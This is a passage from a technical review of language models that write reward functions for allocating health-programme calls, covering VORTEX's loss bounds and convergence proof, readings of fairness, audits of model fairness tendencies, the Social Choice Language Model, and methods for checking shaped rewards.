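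Finally, the bonuses limit how much base utility the programme can lose. Let π₀ be the best policy without the bonus, π₁ the best policy with it, and B(π) the total bonus that a policy expects to collect. Since π₁ is best for the sum,

U(π₁) + B(π₁) ≥ U(π₀) + B(π₀),

and therefore

U(π₀) − U(π₁) ≤ B(π₁) − B(π₀).

Suppose the bonus per call lies between m and M, with m at most zero and M at least zero, and the budget allows n calls. Then B(π₁) is at most Mn and B(π₀) is at least mn, so base utility falls by at most

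(M − m) × n.

In the small case, with a bonus of 0.12 for L, this limit is 12 and the actual loss is 10. With a bonus just above 0.1, the loss and the limit are almost equal, so no smaller limit would hold in general.

In VORTEX's log, the bonus per call is 0.02 for older mothers and −0.01 for younger mothers, a difference of 0.03. With 400 calls a round, base utility can therefore fall by at most 0.03 × 400 = 12 a round, or 2.8% of a base utility of about 432. The logged loss was smaller, at about 0.7%.

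The inequality before the last step gives a tighter limit on the loss if the change in coverage is known. Older mothers' share rose from 47.6% to 53.3%, or about 23 calls a round, so an exact solver should lose at most 0.03 × 23 ≈ 0.7 a round, which is less than 0.2%. The logged loss is more than four times as large. An inexact solver could explain this, but so could chance alone. The totals in the log correspond to about 20 rounds. A rough calculation from the printed probabilities suggests that two simulations of this length would typically differ by about 50 even under the same policy, compared with the logged difference of 63. The log is therefore weak evidence that the preference caused any loss.

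An organisation can use this limit to set a safety margin before running anything. In its health prompt, VORTEX instructs the language model to use numbers between −0.02 and +0.02. Three of these numbers apply to each mother, so the bonus per call could range from −0.06 to +0.06, and the greatest possible loss would be 48 a round, or 11%. The instruction doesn't guarantee this range, but a line of code that clips the bonuses would enforce it. To lose at most 2%, a programme could restrict the gap between the highest and lowest bonus to about 0.022.

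That would be very cautious. In the earlier calculation for low-income mothers, a gap of 0.06 was enough to raise their share from 0.22 to about 0.50. The formula allows a loss of 24 a round at that gap, but the calculated loss was about 4. Simulation gives a better estimate of the likely loss, but the formula gives a ceiling that doesn't depend on how well the language model chose the bonuses.

The ceiling on lost base utility rises by ε if the solver's total can fall short of the best possible by ε. The ceiling applies to base utility calculated from the estimated probabilities, which may differ from what happens in the field. If the bonus rewards weeks of listening instead of calls, n has to count those weeks. The Decision-Language Model has no such ceiling because it replaces the base reward.

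### VORTEX's convergence theorem

Xiong and Tambe claim a stronger guarantee in Theorem 7. If the language model's understanding of the request corresponds to some weight between utility and preference, they conclude that VORTEX's loop converges to bonuses whose policy is Pareto optimal. They make three assumptions:

- The solver always returns an exactly optimal policy.
- The distance C between actual and wished-for coverage is convex in the coverage shares.
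- The verbal feedback is an estimate of the gradient of the weighted objective, with no bias or limited bias, and with bounded variance.

In the proof, each round counts as a small numerical step, new bonuses = old bonuses + η_k × (gradient + noise), with step sizes η_k that shrink at a suitable rate. By a standard theorem, such steps eventually follow a smooth path uphill. The path can end only at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The last part of the proof is an argument that a stationary point is Pareto optimal.

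The first assumption is false for restless bandits of any useful size, because practical solvers only approximate the best policy. The second is harmless, since every f-divergence satisfies it. The third assumes most of what needs to be proved. Under standard theory, a program with nearly unbiased gradient estimates and suitable step sizes would converge to a stationary point, but it is uncertain whether the sentences in VORTEX's prompts behave like such gradient steps.

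Xiong and Tambe call the third assumption the most critical and defend it by pointing to the structured comparison of successive rounds. But that comparison shows only what happened when all six bonuses changed at once, which isn't enough to determine a gradient. In the second round of the printed log, none of the bonuses had changed, so any differences in the feedback were noise. The language model also writes new numbers from scratch, and nothing makes its steps shrink. Estimating the gradient of the weighted objective would also require feedback that reflects the weight and the desired distribution, which nobody has specified.

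The experiments of Melcer and colleagues are also evidence against the assumption. Wrong answers again did no significant harm when a second language model wrote the feedback, an option VORTEX also allows.

The proof has a separate error in Lemma 1. Under Lemma 1, the slope of base utility with respect to a group's bonus equals the number of calls the group receives, so raising the bonus of any group that receives calls would increase base utility. That is impossible when all bonuses are zero, because the solver is already maximising base utility. The lemma applies the envelope theorem to base utility alone, but the theorem gives this slope for the maximised sum of base utility and bonus.

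In the small case with varied gains, a bonus of b gives group L 25 + 250b calls. Base utility is then 51.25 − 125b², so its true slope with respect to b is −250b.

| Bonus per call to L | Calls to L | Slope of base utility in Lemma 1 | True slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 50 | −25 |
| 0.2 | 75 | 75 | −50 |

The error didn't affect the experiments, because VORTEX never computes this gradient. Correcting the formula would repair the lemma if the gradient existed, but in a finite problem it usually doesn't exist in any useful form. A programme with finitely many mothers, states and weeks has finitely many policies that don't randomise. As in the small case, the solver switches between them only when a bonus crosses a threshold, so the gradient is zero everywhere else.

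This obstacle is well known in decision-focused learning, which trains models to predict the inputs of a solver. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems* (Berden, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, 2025) explains that a small change in the inputs either leaves the solution unchanged or makes it jump. *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) starts from the same observation. The usual remedies, none of which VORTEX uses, are to smooth the optimisation problem, add random perturbations to the inputs, or train on a substitute objective that has a useful gradient.

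If the objective is flat almost everywhere, almost every set of bonuses is a stationary point, including all zeros. Convergence to a stationary point then guarantees little more than that the bonuses stopped changing. The final step of the proof also assumes that the two-goal problem is convex. The theorem doesn't state this assumption, which fails when the outcome jumps as the bonuses change.

Part of the conclusion holds for a simpler reason that doesn't depend on feedback. Suppose there is a single feature with two values (such as low and high income), a fixed number of calls, an exact solver and a positive bonus for one group. If the group's share of calls has not passed the desired share, the policy is Pareto optimal, because any policy at least as close to the desired share must give the group at least as many calls, and no such policy has higher base utility. This holds in every round,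 even if the language model picks the bonus at random.

The argument fails once the share exceeds the wish, and VORTEX's main result may be such a case. If the wish was the 50% target in the prompt, the published share of 0.75 for low-income mothers isn't Pareto optimal. In the earlier calculation, a smaller bonus gave a share of about 0.50, which is closer to the target, and raised base utility from about 419 to about 429. Xiong and Tambe could reply that the wish was for 0.75 or more, which would make the policy Pareto optimal. But if the wish can be whatever share the loop reached, the theorem doesn't assure the manager that she got what she asked for.

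## What does the model decide when a request is vague or has several parts?

A manager who asks for "somewhat more" calls to a group doesn't say how many more. If she asks for a fair division of the calls, she doesn't say what the division should make equal. The solver needs a definite reward in both cases, so the manager, the engineer who writes the prompt, or the language model has to specify what is missing.

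### Four readings of "fair"

In the small case, suppose the manager asks the programme to share the 100 calls fairly between groups H and L. The simplest reading is that each group should get 50.

She could also mean that both groups should benefit equally. A call adds 0.4 in L and 0.5 in H, so L needs more calls to gain as much. If x calls go to L, the gains are equal when 0.4x = 0.5(100 − x), which gives about 56 calls to L.

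A third reading concerns where the groups end up. Suppose that another 60 members of H and 30 members of L already listen and need no call. The groups finish with equal numbers of listeners when

30 + 0.4x = 60 + 0.5(100 − x),

which gives about 89 calls to L.

Finally, she might want as many calls as possible to go to L while the programme keeps 95% of its base utility. Each call moved to L lowers utility by 0.1, and the programme can lose 2.5 (5% of 50), so she can move 25 calls.

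| Reading of the request | Calls to L | Base utility |
|---|---|---|
| As many as possible while keeping 95% of base utility | 25 | 47.5 |
| Equal calls | 50 | 45 |
| Equal benefit from the calls | 56 | 44.4 |
| Equal numbers of listeners afterwards | 89 | 41.1 |

These readings still leave choices open, such as whether to count existing listeners. If they are counted, H has 160 members and L has 130, so equal rates of listening would require about 74 calls to L instead of 89. Any bonus for L that a language model writes will favour some point in this range, whether or not the output states the choice.

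### Welfare functions

Economists make such choices explicit with a *welfare function*, a formula that combines the outcomes of several groups into one number. Three are especially common:

- The utilitarian function adds the outcomes.
- The Nash function multiplies them.
- The egalitarian function takes the smallest.

In the small case, if L gets x of the 100 calls, H gains 0.5(100 − x) and L gains 0.4x. The utilitarian function is highest when L gets no calls. The Nash function is 0.2x(100 − x), which is highest when L gets 50. The egalitarian function is highest when L gets about 56, where H and L benefit equally.

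All three belong to one family, the generalised p-mean. For outcomes s₁ to s_n, it is

((s₁^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p), with p at most 1.

At p = 1, this is the average, which ranks plans the same way the sum does. As p approaches 0, it ranks them the same way the product does, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the smallest outcome. In the small case, p = 0.5 gives 44 calls to L and p = −1 gives 53.

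A welfare function does not specify which outcomes to put into it. If the outcomes are the final numbers of listeners instead of the gains, L gets 72 or 73 calls under the Nash function and 89 under the egalitarian function.

The right welfare function can also depend on circumstances. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) gives the example of triage, in which medical staff decide which patients to treat first. In normal times they often give priority to the worst-off, but in a disaster or pandemic they put more weight on who is likely to survive. A programme's welfare function could therefore need to change in an emergency even if the manager's request stayed the same.

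### What language models choose

If nobody specifies how to interpret a request, the language model's own tendencies affect which interpretation it uses. Several audits from 2025 and 2026 tested these tendencies by asking models to divide resources or judge a division. None asked models to write a reward function, so the audits are only indirect evidence about methods like VORTEX.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models small problems in which a few people value the same items differently. In one example, the first person values three items at 45, 20 and 35, and the second values them at 35, 40 and 25.

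| First person gets | Second person gets | Values received | What the division achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 3 | Item 1 | 35 and 35 | Equal outcomes |
| Item 1 | Item 2 | 45 and 40 | Neither prefers the other's share (envy-freeness) |
| Item 1 | Items 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 | The worse-off person does as well as possible |
| Items 1 and 3 | Item 2 | 80 and 40 | The highest total |

The researchers gave each model ten such problems, 100 times each, and compared the answers with those of people in an earlier study. People often chose equal outcomes, while the models more often chose envy-free or efficient divisions. In one problem with a single perfectly equal division, 32.6% of people chose it. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other three models never did.

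The models' answers are defensible because, in nine of the ten problems, the most equal division was wasteful. Another division would have made someone better off and nobody worse off. The first row of the table is an example, since both people do better in the second row. But a manager who wanted equality would not have got it, and telling the models to care about equality did little to change this. With that instruction, GPT-4o minimised inequality in about 17% of its answers, and the other models almost never did.

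Results differed when Hosseini and Khanna had models choose from a menu of divisions that people had often proposed. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal division more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it more than 70% of the time in all but one. The other two models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3, almost never did. The difference between choosing from a menu and proposing a division may be partly because equal divisions are hard to find. In their explanations, the models often described handing out items one at a time to whoever valued them most, which rarely produces an equal division. A model could therefore write an unequal reward even if it would have picked a more equal one from a list.

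*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a longer problem. Each model assigned a series of tasks to 12 smaller language models of differing ability. The researchers measured fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so that 1 means every recipient got the same number of tasks, and efficiency as tasks solved per unit of cost. Random assignment scored 0.82 for fairness, while the 20 models scored between 0.42 and 0.64 because they gave most tasks to the strongest recipients.

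The models did not trade fairness for efficiency well, though concentrating tasks could be a sensible way to do so. The best model reached 30.1 on the benchmark's combined score, which multiplies fairness by efficiency. A simple rule that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest scored 36.5, and another that favoured the recipients with the best returns scored 31.2.

Models showed the opposite tendency in medical cases. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 rare-disease cases, each with two medically defensible options that favoured different ethical values. All the models tended to put justice ahead of the patient's benefit or wishes. Their answers mostly treated justice as an equal distribution of resources and gave little weight to who was sickest.

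The models leaned towards efficiency when assigning tasks and towards equal distribution in hospital cases, and a request for calls to mothers resembles both. These results therefore do not show a single default that an engineer could learn and correct for.

### How the wording changes the answer

How a question is posed can change which idea of fairness a model applies. In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), Lukk asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people requesting help with medical bills, rent or education. When the requests differed only in names that suggested race or gender, the median model split the money equally every time. When the requests also described different situations, the median model split it equally in 2% of race comparisons and 28% of gender comparisons.

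Different situations can justify different amounts, so Lukk balanced the situations across groups to isolate the effect of the names. The average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 in the obvious comparisons to $121 in the disguised ones. An organisation that tested its model only on obvious comparisons would underestimate the gap.

The stated cause of a person's need mattered much more. People whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than people whose hardship came from their own choice, such as quitting a job. Among people with a stigmatised problem such as drinking, those who were taking steps to recover received $795 more than those who weren't. A manager who explains why a group has stopped listening might therefore unintentionally change the size of the group's bonus, although nobody has tested this with reward functions.

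*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 150 people on the same questions about dividing ten items among four pirates. Some questions were about whether one's own share was acceptable, and others were about whether one would swap it for another pirate's. People accepted their share 73% of the time but declined to swap only 31% of the time. Most models also rated fewer shares as fair when offered a swap, but DeepSeek-R1 rated more as fair, 46% compared with 25%.

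The written reasoning of three models helps explain the effect. When they were shown only their own share, they mostly checked whether it was worth at least a quarter of the total. When they were offered a swap and the division was not envy-free, they mostly considered only their own payoff. Han and colleagues point out that the standard of fairness in a system built on such a model therefore depends on which question its designers happened to ask.

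Other details of the prompt matter too. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its fairness score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening models with penalties for inequality raised their fairness scores by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency. In the medical cases, models favoured justice when a committee was deciding, the patient's benefit when clinicians were, and the patient's wishes when the patient was. (Zhao and colleagues took the decision-maker from each story and did not vary it within a story, so committee cases may have differed in other ways.)

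### One answer where people disagree

Across all questions, the models in Han and colleagues' study gave the same answer as the matched person between 55% and 67% of the time. Newer and larger models did no better. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent, agreed 61% of the time, while the much smaller Phi-4 had the highest agreement. No model could reach 100%, because people also disagree with one another. Agreement was highest for very small and very large shares, where people also mostly agreed with one another.

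Models also vary less in their answers than people do. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked which of two patients should receive a kidney, given their age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Across 14 such choices, people gave the less popular answer 17% of the time, while eight models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. The models rarely chose to flip a coin when that was an option.

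Consistency is useful if a manager wants the same request to produce the same policy next month, but it can make a contested choice look settled. If half of a programme's staff understand "fair" as equal calls and half as equal numbers of listeners, they won't learn from a single reward for L that they disagree.

The prompts in *Balancing Act* leave this kind of choice to the model explicitly. In one, Verma and colleagues tell the model that it is "upto you" which features represent a preference, and that "low" could mean the lowest bracket or the lowest three. For a request to focus on people with a low value of feature A, the printed reward is

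2s + s × (1 × [lowest fifth] + 0.5 × [second-lowest fifth]).

A week of engagement counts as 3 in the lowest fifth, 2.5 in the next fifth and 2 elsewhere. The model therefore defined who counts as low and set the lowest group's weight at 1.5 times the normal weight. Another candidate reward for the same request gives weight only to the lowest fifth.

The model can also get the group wrong. For "Focus on the young mothers by age", the printed reward is s × [6th to 9th grade completed]. This rewards listening only by people with that level of schooling, whatever their age.

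### The Social Choice Language Model

When a request has two parts, the language model also has to decide how to balance them. For example, "Prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries" names two groups that may compete for the same calls. In the Decision-Language Model, the language model chooses the balance when it picks a reward. Verma and colleagues found that it sometimes picked a reward that strongly favoured one group, or one that harmed a group even though another candidate would have served both groups better.

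Their Social Choice Language Model takes the final choice away from the language model. It has three steps.

1. The language model writes candidate rewards through the same loop as in the Decision-Language Model, with four in each of five rounds, but all 20 stay in the running.
2. A program scores every candidate separately on each part of the request.
3. A welfare function chosen by the user combines the scores, and the candidate with the highest result wins.

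The name comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Here the parts of the request correspond to voters, and the candidate rewards correspond to the options.

There are two ways to get the scores. In the simulator version, the language model writes a separate reward for each part of the request, such as one for low-income mothers alone. The software then simulates each candidate's policy, adds up the separate reward it earns, and calculates the percentage change from what the policy the programme would otherwise use earns. In the version that needs less computation, a language model reads the candidate and each group's engagement and grades the match from 1 to 5.

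The tests had 2,100 people and 12 weekly rounds, with 210 calls in each round. Each two-part request combined two of three features (age, income and education) with a preference for high or low values of each, which gives 12 possible requests. Verma and colleagues ran each request on 15 simulated populations. For the main tests, they used ARMMAN's records to estimate how mothers behave without calls, but generated the effects of calls artificially because real calls were too rare for good estimates. The language model was Gemini Pro.

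The table shows changes in engagement compared with the old policy. The first column is the sum of the percentage changes for the two named groups, and the second is the change for whichever group did worse.

| Method | Sum for both groups | Worse-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model | +6.2% | −5.3% |
| Simulator scores, utilitarian | +21.5% | +2.2% |
| Simulator scores, Nash | +20.6% | +2.1% |
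| Simulator scores, egalitarian | +11.5% | +2.1% |
| Language model grades, utilitarian | +8.7% | −6.5% |
| Language model grades, egalitarian | +8.2% | −1.6% |
| Language model grades, Nash | −0.7% | −9.9% |

With simulator scores, the method clearly beats the Decision-Language Model, which on average left one of the two groups worse off than if the manager had asked for nothing. The method did much less well with grades from a language model. Verma and colleagues conclude that it still beats the Decision-Language Model when it uses these grades, but in these figures it often does worse than that model for the less favoured group.

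The egalitarian function here did no better than the utilitarian function for the worse-served group, which it is meant to protect, and gave the other group about half as much (9.4% against 19.3%). One likely reason is that the program chose rewards using the language model's definition of "low income", while the researchers measured the results for the lowest bracket alone.

Whether the method appears to work depends on that definition. If "low" and "high" each cover the two most extreme brackets, the utilitarian version's combined gain falls from 21.5% to 10.6%. If they each cover three, it becomes a loss of 3.4%, and the Decision-Language Model's result falls to a loss of 8.7%. The utilitarian version still does better, but for a manager who counts the lowest three brackets as "low income", the request would have backfired under both methods.

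### Side effects on unnamed groups

A request about one feature also affects others, because features are correlated. In one of Verma and colleagues' examples, prioritising low-income mothers reduced engagement among highly educated mothers, who were not mentioned in the request.

They tried two ways to prevent this. First, they asked the language model to avoid changing the distribution of engagement for features outside the request. Second, they treated each unmentioned feature as a further part of the request and had the program score it. The score uses the earth mover's distance, which measures how much engagement has to move between brackets, and how far, to turn the old distribution into the new one. The test covered the 12 two-part requests and six simpler ones.

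| Method | Change for the named groups | Shift in unmentioned features |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Language Model, named groups only | +6.8% | 0.302 |
| Decision-Language Model, asked in words to avoid shifts | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Social Choice Language Model, named groups only | +13.1% | 0.316 |
| Social Choice Language Model, shifts scored | +15.4% | 0.099 |

Asking in words barely reduced the shift and eliminated the gain for the groups the manager had named. Scoring the shift reduced it by more than two thirds. The language model had the old distribution in its prompt, so a lack of information doesn't fully explain the difference. This early Gemini model was evidently bad at comparing dozens of numbers across several candidates. A newer model might do better, but a program can make the comparison easily and exactly.

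Oddly, the gain for the named groups rose from 13.1% to 15.4% when the program had an additional goal to satisfy. The standard errors are about 0.9 percentage points each, so the increase could be chance. Another explanation may be that the scores for the named groups were imperfect and the extra scores steered the program away from some bad candidates.

Verma and colleagues also measured total engagement, which the Decision-Language Model lowered by 6.2%. Asking for a high total in words reduced the loss only to 5.7%, while scoring the total in the Social Choice Language Model reduced it to 3.9%. When the program scored both the total and the shifts, the loss was also 3.9%, and the named groups gained 11.5%.

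However, the score counts any shift in a feature outside the request as harm, even when the shift is desirable. For example, if a request to favour low-income mothers also moved calls towards less educated mothers, ARMMAN would probably have welcomed the shift, since it wanted to favour both groups.

### How scores can mislead the welfare function

The scores are estimates, and Verma and colleagues prove a limit on how much welfare can be lost to errors in them. If every estimated score is between α and 1/α times the true score, where α is between 0 and 1, then the chosen candidate's true welfare is at least α² times that of the best candidate in the pool. The relative loss, or *regret*, is therefore at most 1 − α².

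With α = 0.9, the limit is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Suppose the best candidate has a true welfare of 100 but is estimated at 90, while another has a true welfare of 81 and is also estimated at 90. The program could then choose the second. The 0.9 is squared because the errors can underrate the best candidate and overrate its rival at the same time. The proof works for every p-mean because multiplying all the scores by the same factor multiplies the mean by that factor, and raising a score never lowers the mean.

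A possible loss of 19% is large compared with the gains in these tests. If one candidate improves welfare by 20% over the old policy, the chosen candidate is guaranteed only 0.81 × 1.2 = 0.97 times the old policy's welfare, so it could be worse than changing nothing. The best simulator version raised engagement by about 11% per named group. The scores would have to be accurate to within about 5% to guarantee that errors couldn't cancel a gain of that size.

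The theorem also requires positive scores, but a percentage change is negative when a group loses. The Nash function multiplies the scores, so it gives two losses of 10% the same value as two gains of 10%. Using the ratio to the old policy (0.9 or 1.1) instead of the percentage change would avoid the problem.

The program rescales scores for shifts and total engagement so that the worst candidate in the pool gets 0 and the best gets 1. This is another weakness, because a candidate nobody would choose can change the winner. It can happen, for example, when the program adds the rescaled gain for a named group to the rescaled shift in an unmentioned feature.

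| Candidate | Gain | Shift | Total score without D | Total score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
| B | 6% | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.48 |
| C | 0% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 0% | 0.9 | – | 0 |

B wins without D, but adding D makes A win, even though D is bad in every respect, because D's huge shift makes the difference between A and B look small. One terrible reward from the language model can therefore change how the program trades off the manager's goals. Fixed scales, such as a stated number of points per 0.1 of shift, would prevent this, but someone would have to choose them.

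### The return of formal definitions

The Social Choice Language Model works better on two-part requests partly because it uses the kind of formula that VORTEX was meant to avoid. Someone has to define a score for each goal, choose the welfare function and decide how much each goal counts.

Leaving the last of these at its default is also a decision. If there are three features and the request is about one of them, the program scores one wish and two shifts, and the utilitarian function counts all three equally. With ten features, the wish would have the same weight as each of nine shifts. Verma and colleagues let users weight the goals differently, which solves the problem but requires the manager to supply more numbers.

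Meeting these demands is still easier than writing a formal constraint. The manager doesn't have to specify a coverage share, such as the 50% target in VORTEX's prompt, and she needs no mathematics to understand the difference between helping both groups equally and giving the most help in total. Her choice is also on record, so a colleague can question it.

The language model still has some influence because it writes the separate rewards used to calculate the simulator scores. If it again took "young mothers" to mean mothers with a certain level of schooling, the program would give high scores to candidates with the same mistake. A person could check these rewards fairly easily, since each covers only one part of the request.

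An organisation that is willing to write down a welfare function may not need a language model to write rewards at all. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, add fairness directly to the values that an existing solver has already calculated. For each possible action, their method estimates how much a fairness formula F would improve if the person's running total rose by the value of that action. The aim is to maximise

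(1 − β) × total utility + β × F,

where β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on fairness. One option for F is α-fairness, which adds up z^(1−α)/(1−α) over everyone's totals z, or log z when α = 1. (This α is unrelated to the one in the regret bound.) It ranks outcomes in the same way as the p-mean with p = 1 − α, so it covers the same range from utilitarian to egalitarian.

Kumar and Yeoh's method needs no retraining, and they tested it on ride-sharing, homelessness prevention and job allocation. It uses running totals, so it can favour people who have received little so far. But the user has to supply F and β as numbers and formulas. A manager who can only describe the group she is worried about would still need a person or program to translate her description into that form.

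## How can one check that the shaped objective matches what was meant?

In the small case with 100 calls, suppose a manager asks for somewhat more calls to group L, a language model writes a bonus of 0.12 for each call to L, and the solver sends all 100 calls there. The manager can see this isn't what she asked for, but she can't tell from the list of calls what went wrong. Here the bonus was unsuitable and the solver maximised it correctly, but a good bonus with a faulty solver could produce an equally bad list. A list that looks right in the simulator could also still fail with real mothers.

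These faults need separate checks. One compares the reward with the manager's judgement, another compares the policy with the reward, and a third compares the simulated results with data not used to build the plan.

### Ranking whole plans

A manager who can't write a reward can usually choose between two finished plans. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such choices into a score for a reward, which they call the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the full record of states and actions in one run of a policy. In the small case, it is one complete allocation of the calls. A person ranks several trajectories, a program adds up the reward for each, and the coefficient measures how well the two orders agree:

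(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. A coefficient of 1 means the rankings fully agree, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose the manager likes an even split best, giving everything to L second best, and giving everything to H least.

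| Plan | Manager's rank | Base utility | Total bonus at 0.12 per call to L | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 calls to each group | 1 | 45 | 6 | 51 |
| All 100 calls to L | 2 | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| All 100 calls to H | 3 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The two orders agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. Changing the size of the bonus can't raise it, because the total for the even split is always halfway between the totals for the other two plans, so the even split never ranks first. Any bonus above 0.1 gives 1/3, even one as large as 5, and any bonus below 0.1 gives −1/3. If the coefficient stays low at every bonus size, the reward probably has the wrong form for the preference.

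If gains vary within the groups, as in the version of the case used earlier, a bonus of 0.12 gives the three plans totals of 56, 52 and 50. These totals match the manager's order, so the coefficient is 1. But every bonus between 0.1 and 0.2 also gives a coefficient of 1, and over that range L's calls rise from 50 to 75. Three plans are too few to distinguish these bonuses. If she also ranks a fourth plan, with 75 calls to L, and puts it second, only bonuses between 0.1 and 0.15 still give a coefficient of 1, and L then gets between 50 and 62 calls.

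The coefficient can also compare policies whose results depend on chance, by using their expected total reward. In an example by Muslimani and colleagues, a reward gives 10 for a safe car trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks this driver above the parked car, though most people would rather stay parked. This is the only one of the six pairs that the reward ranks wrongly, so its coefficient is still 0.67. Because a fairly high score can hide a serious error like this, it is worth reading the pairs on which the rankings disagree as well as the score.

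Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that, for processes that never end, potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if and only if the compared trajectories have the same distribution of starting states. Shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from each trajectory's total reward, and these subtractions cancel only when the starting states match. An analyst should therefore simulate every plan with the same mothers, starting in the same states.

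### Does the coefficient help people choose rewards?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, using a small grid game where an agent must find food and water. The participants saw 12 ranked trajectories and then chose between pairs of reward functions. When they had only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than chance. They were right 93% of the time when they also had the coefficient, and 95% of the time when they had both the coefficient and a chart of the rankings.

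This result is weaker than it seems. The ranking was supposed to come from an expert, but the researchers generated it from the number of steps the agent spent without hunger, which was also their measure of a good agent, so participants could do well by picking the reward with the higher coefficient. The study shows that people can use the coefficient when the ranking it is based on is right, but a real manager's ranking may be inconsistent or mistaken.

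A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used real human judgements. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of video clips of a simulated lunar lander and chose the better landing in each. Eleven practitioners then set eight reward weights for the lander. All of them could see the total reward of each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

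The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny. The control group's mean and standard error are both 0.20, so one of its five members must have succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never. Participants who had the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it. Agents trained on the lander's standard reward succeeded every time, so a reward can agree well with a set of rankings and still train a mediocre agent.

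It is also unclear how many plans a manager would have to rank. In the grid game, coefficients from 12 trajectories were close to those from 1,200. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used the coefficient to discard unpromising rewards that a language model had written for a racing game. The coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to predict clearly better than chance which rewards would train better drivers, and the paper's own runs had collected at most 40. A full ranking of 12 trajectories contains 66 comparisons, so the two findings conflict less than they appear to.

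The choice of plans matters as much as their number. If the plans differ only in how many calls low-income mothers receive, the ranking can't show that a reward leaves out older mothers with little education. So some of the plans should give the named group the same share of calls but differ in how they treat other groups.

### Comparing one reward with another

Researchers have also developed measures of the distance between two reward functions. The best known is EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first converts both rewards to a standard form, so that potential-based shaping makes no difference. It then computes the correlation ρ between the standardised rewards over a sample of transitions, and the distance is

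√((1 − ρ)/2).

This measure is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. It requires no policy training, and it puts an upper bound on how much reward an organisation can lose by optimising one reward when it meant the other.

EPIC doesn't account for the environment's dynamics, so it can compare rewards on impossible transitions. If a mother's income is part of her state, for example, it may compare two rewards on weeks in which she moves from low to high income overnight. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) found that EPIC could assign large distances to rewards that trained similar policies, and proposed a measure called DARD that accounts for the real dynamics. *STARC* (2023) introduced a family of measures that, in its experiments, tracked the worst-case loss more closely than EPIC or DARD. But these measures need value functions, which can take almost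 as much computation as finding a policy, according to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025).

All of these measures compare the shaped reward with a second one. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for cases where the true reward is available. A manager with a vague request has no such reward, and if she did, she could give it directly to the solver. The measures are more useful to researchers who have written down an intended reward, as Behari and colleagues did for their 16 requests, or to an engineer who wants to know how much the reward has changed since last month.

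Even then, a small distance doesn't guarantee a similar list of calls. In the small case with identical gains, a bonus of 0.09 instead of the intended 0.11 sends every call to H instead of L. Under the intended reward, this list earns 50 and the best list earns 51. The loss is small, as the theory predicts, even though the coverage is completely reversed.

### Sweeping the size of the bonus

Once the reward ranks plans roughly as the manager would, an analyst can check what the solver does with it. The simplest method is to run the sweep suggested earlier as a baseline for VORTEX and plot base utility against the named group's coverage share. The manager can then pick out the point on the curve that she had in mind.

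The same plot can expose a faulty solver. If raising the bonus from b₁ to b₂ gives L more calls, the base utility lost per extra call must lie between b₁ and b₂. This follows from the two inequalities behind the earlier result that a larger bonus never reduces a group's calls. In the small case with varied gains, raising the bonus from 0.1 to 0.2 moves 25 calls to L and lowers base utility from 50 to 46.25, a loss of 0.15 per call. A loss of 0.3 per call would mean that the solver is inexact or the simulation is noisy.

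The analyst can measure the solver's error by comparing its policy with a constrained optimum. If the policy gives L 50 calls, she computes the highest base utility of any plan that gives L at least 50 calls. With varied gains, that utility is 50. If the solver's policy earned only 48, the 2-unit shortfall would be the solver's error, and changing the bonus would not reliably remove it. For a large restless bandit, the exact optimum is too hard to compute, but she can solve the relaxed problem of Wang and colleagues, in which the budget holds only on average. The relaxed problem allows every plan that the original allows, so its optimum is an upper bound on the original's. A policy with utility close to this bound must be close to optimal, but a larger gap may be due to the solver or to the relaxation.

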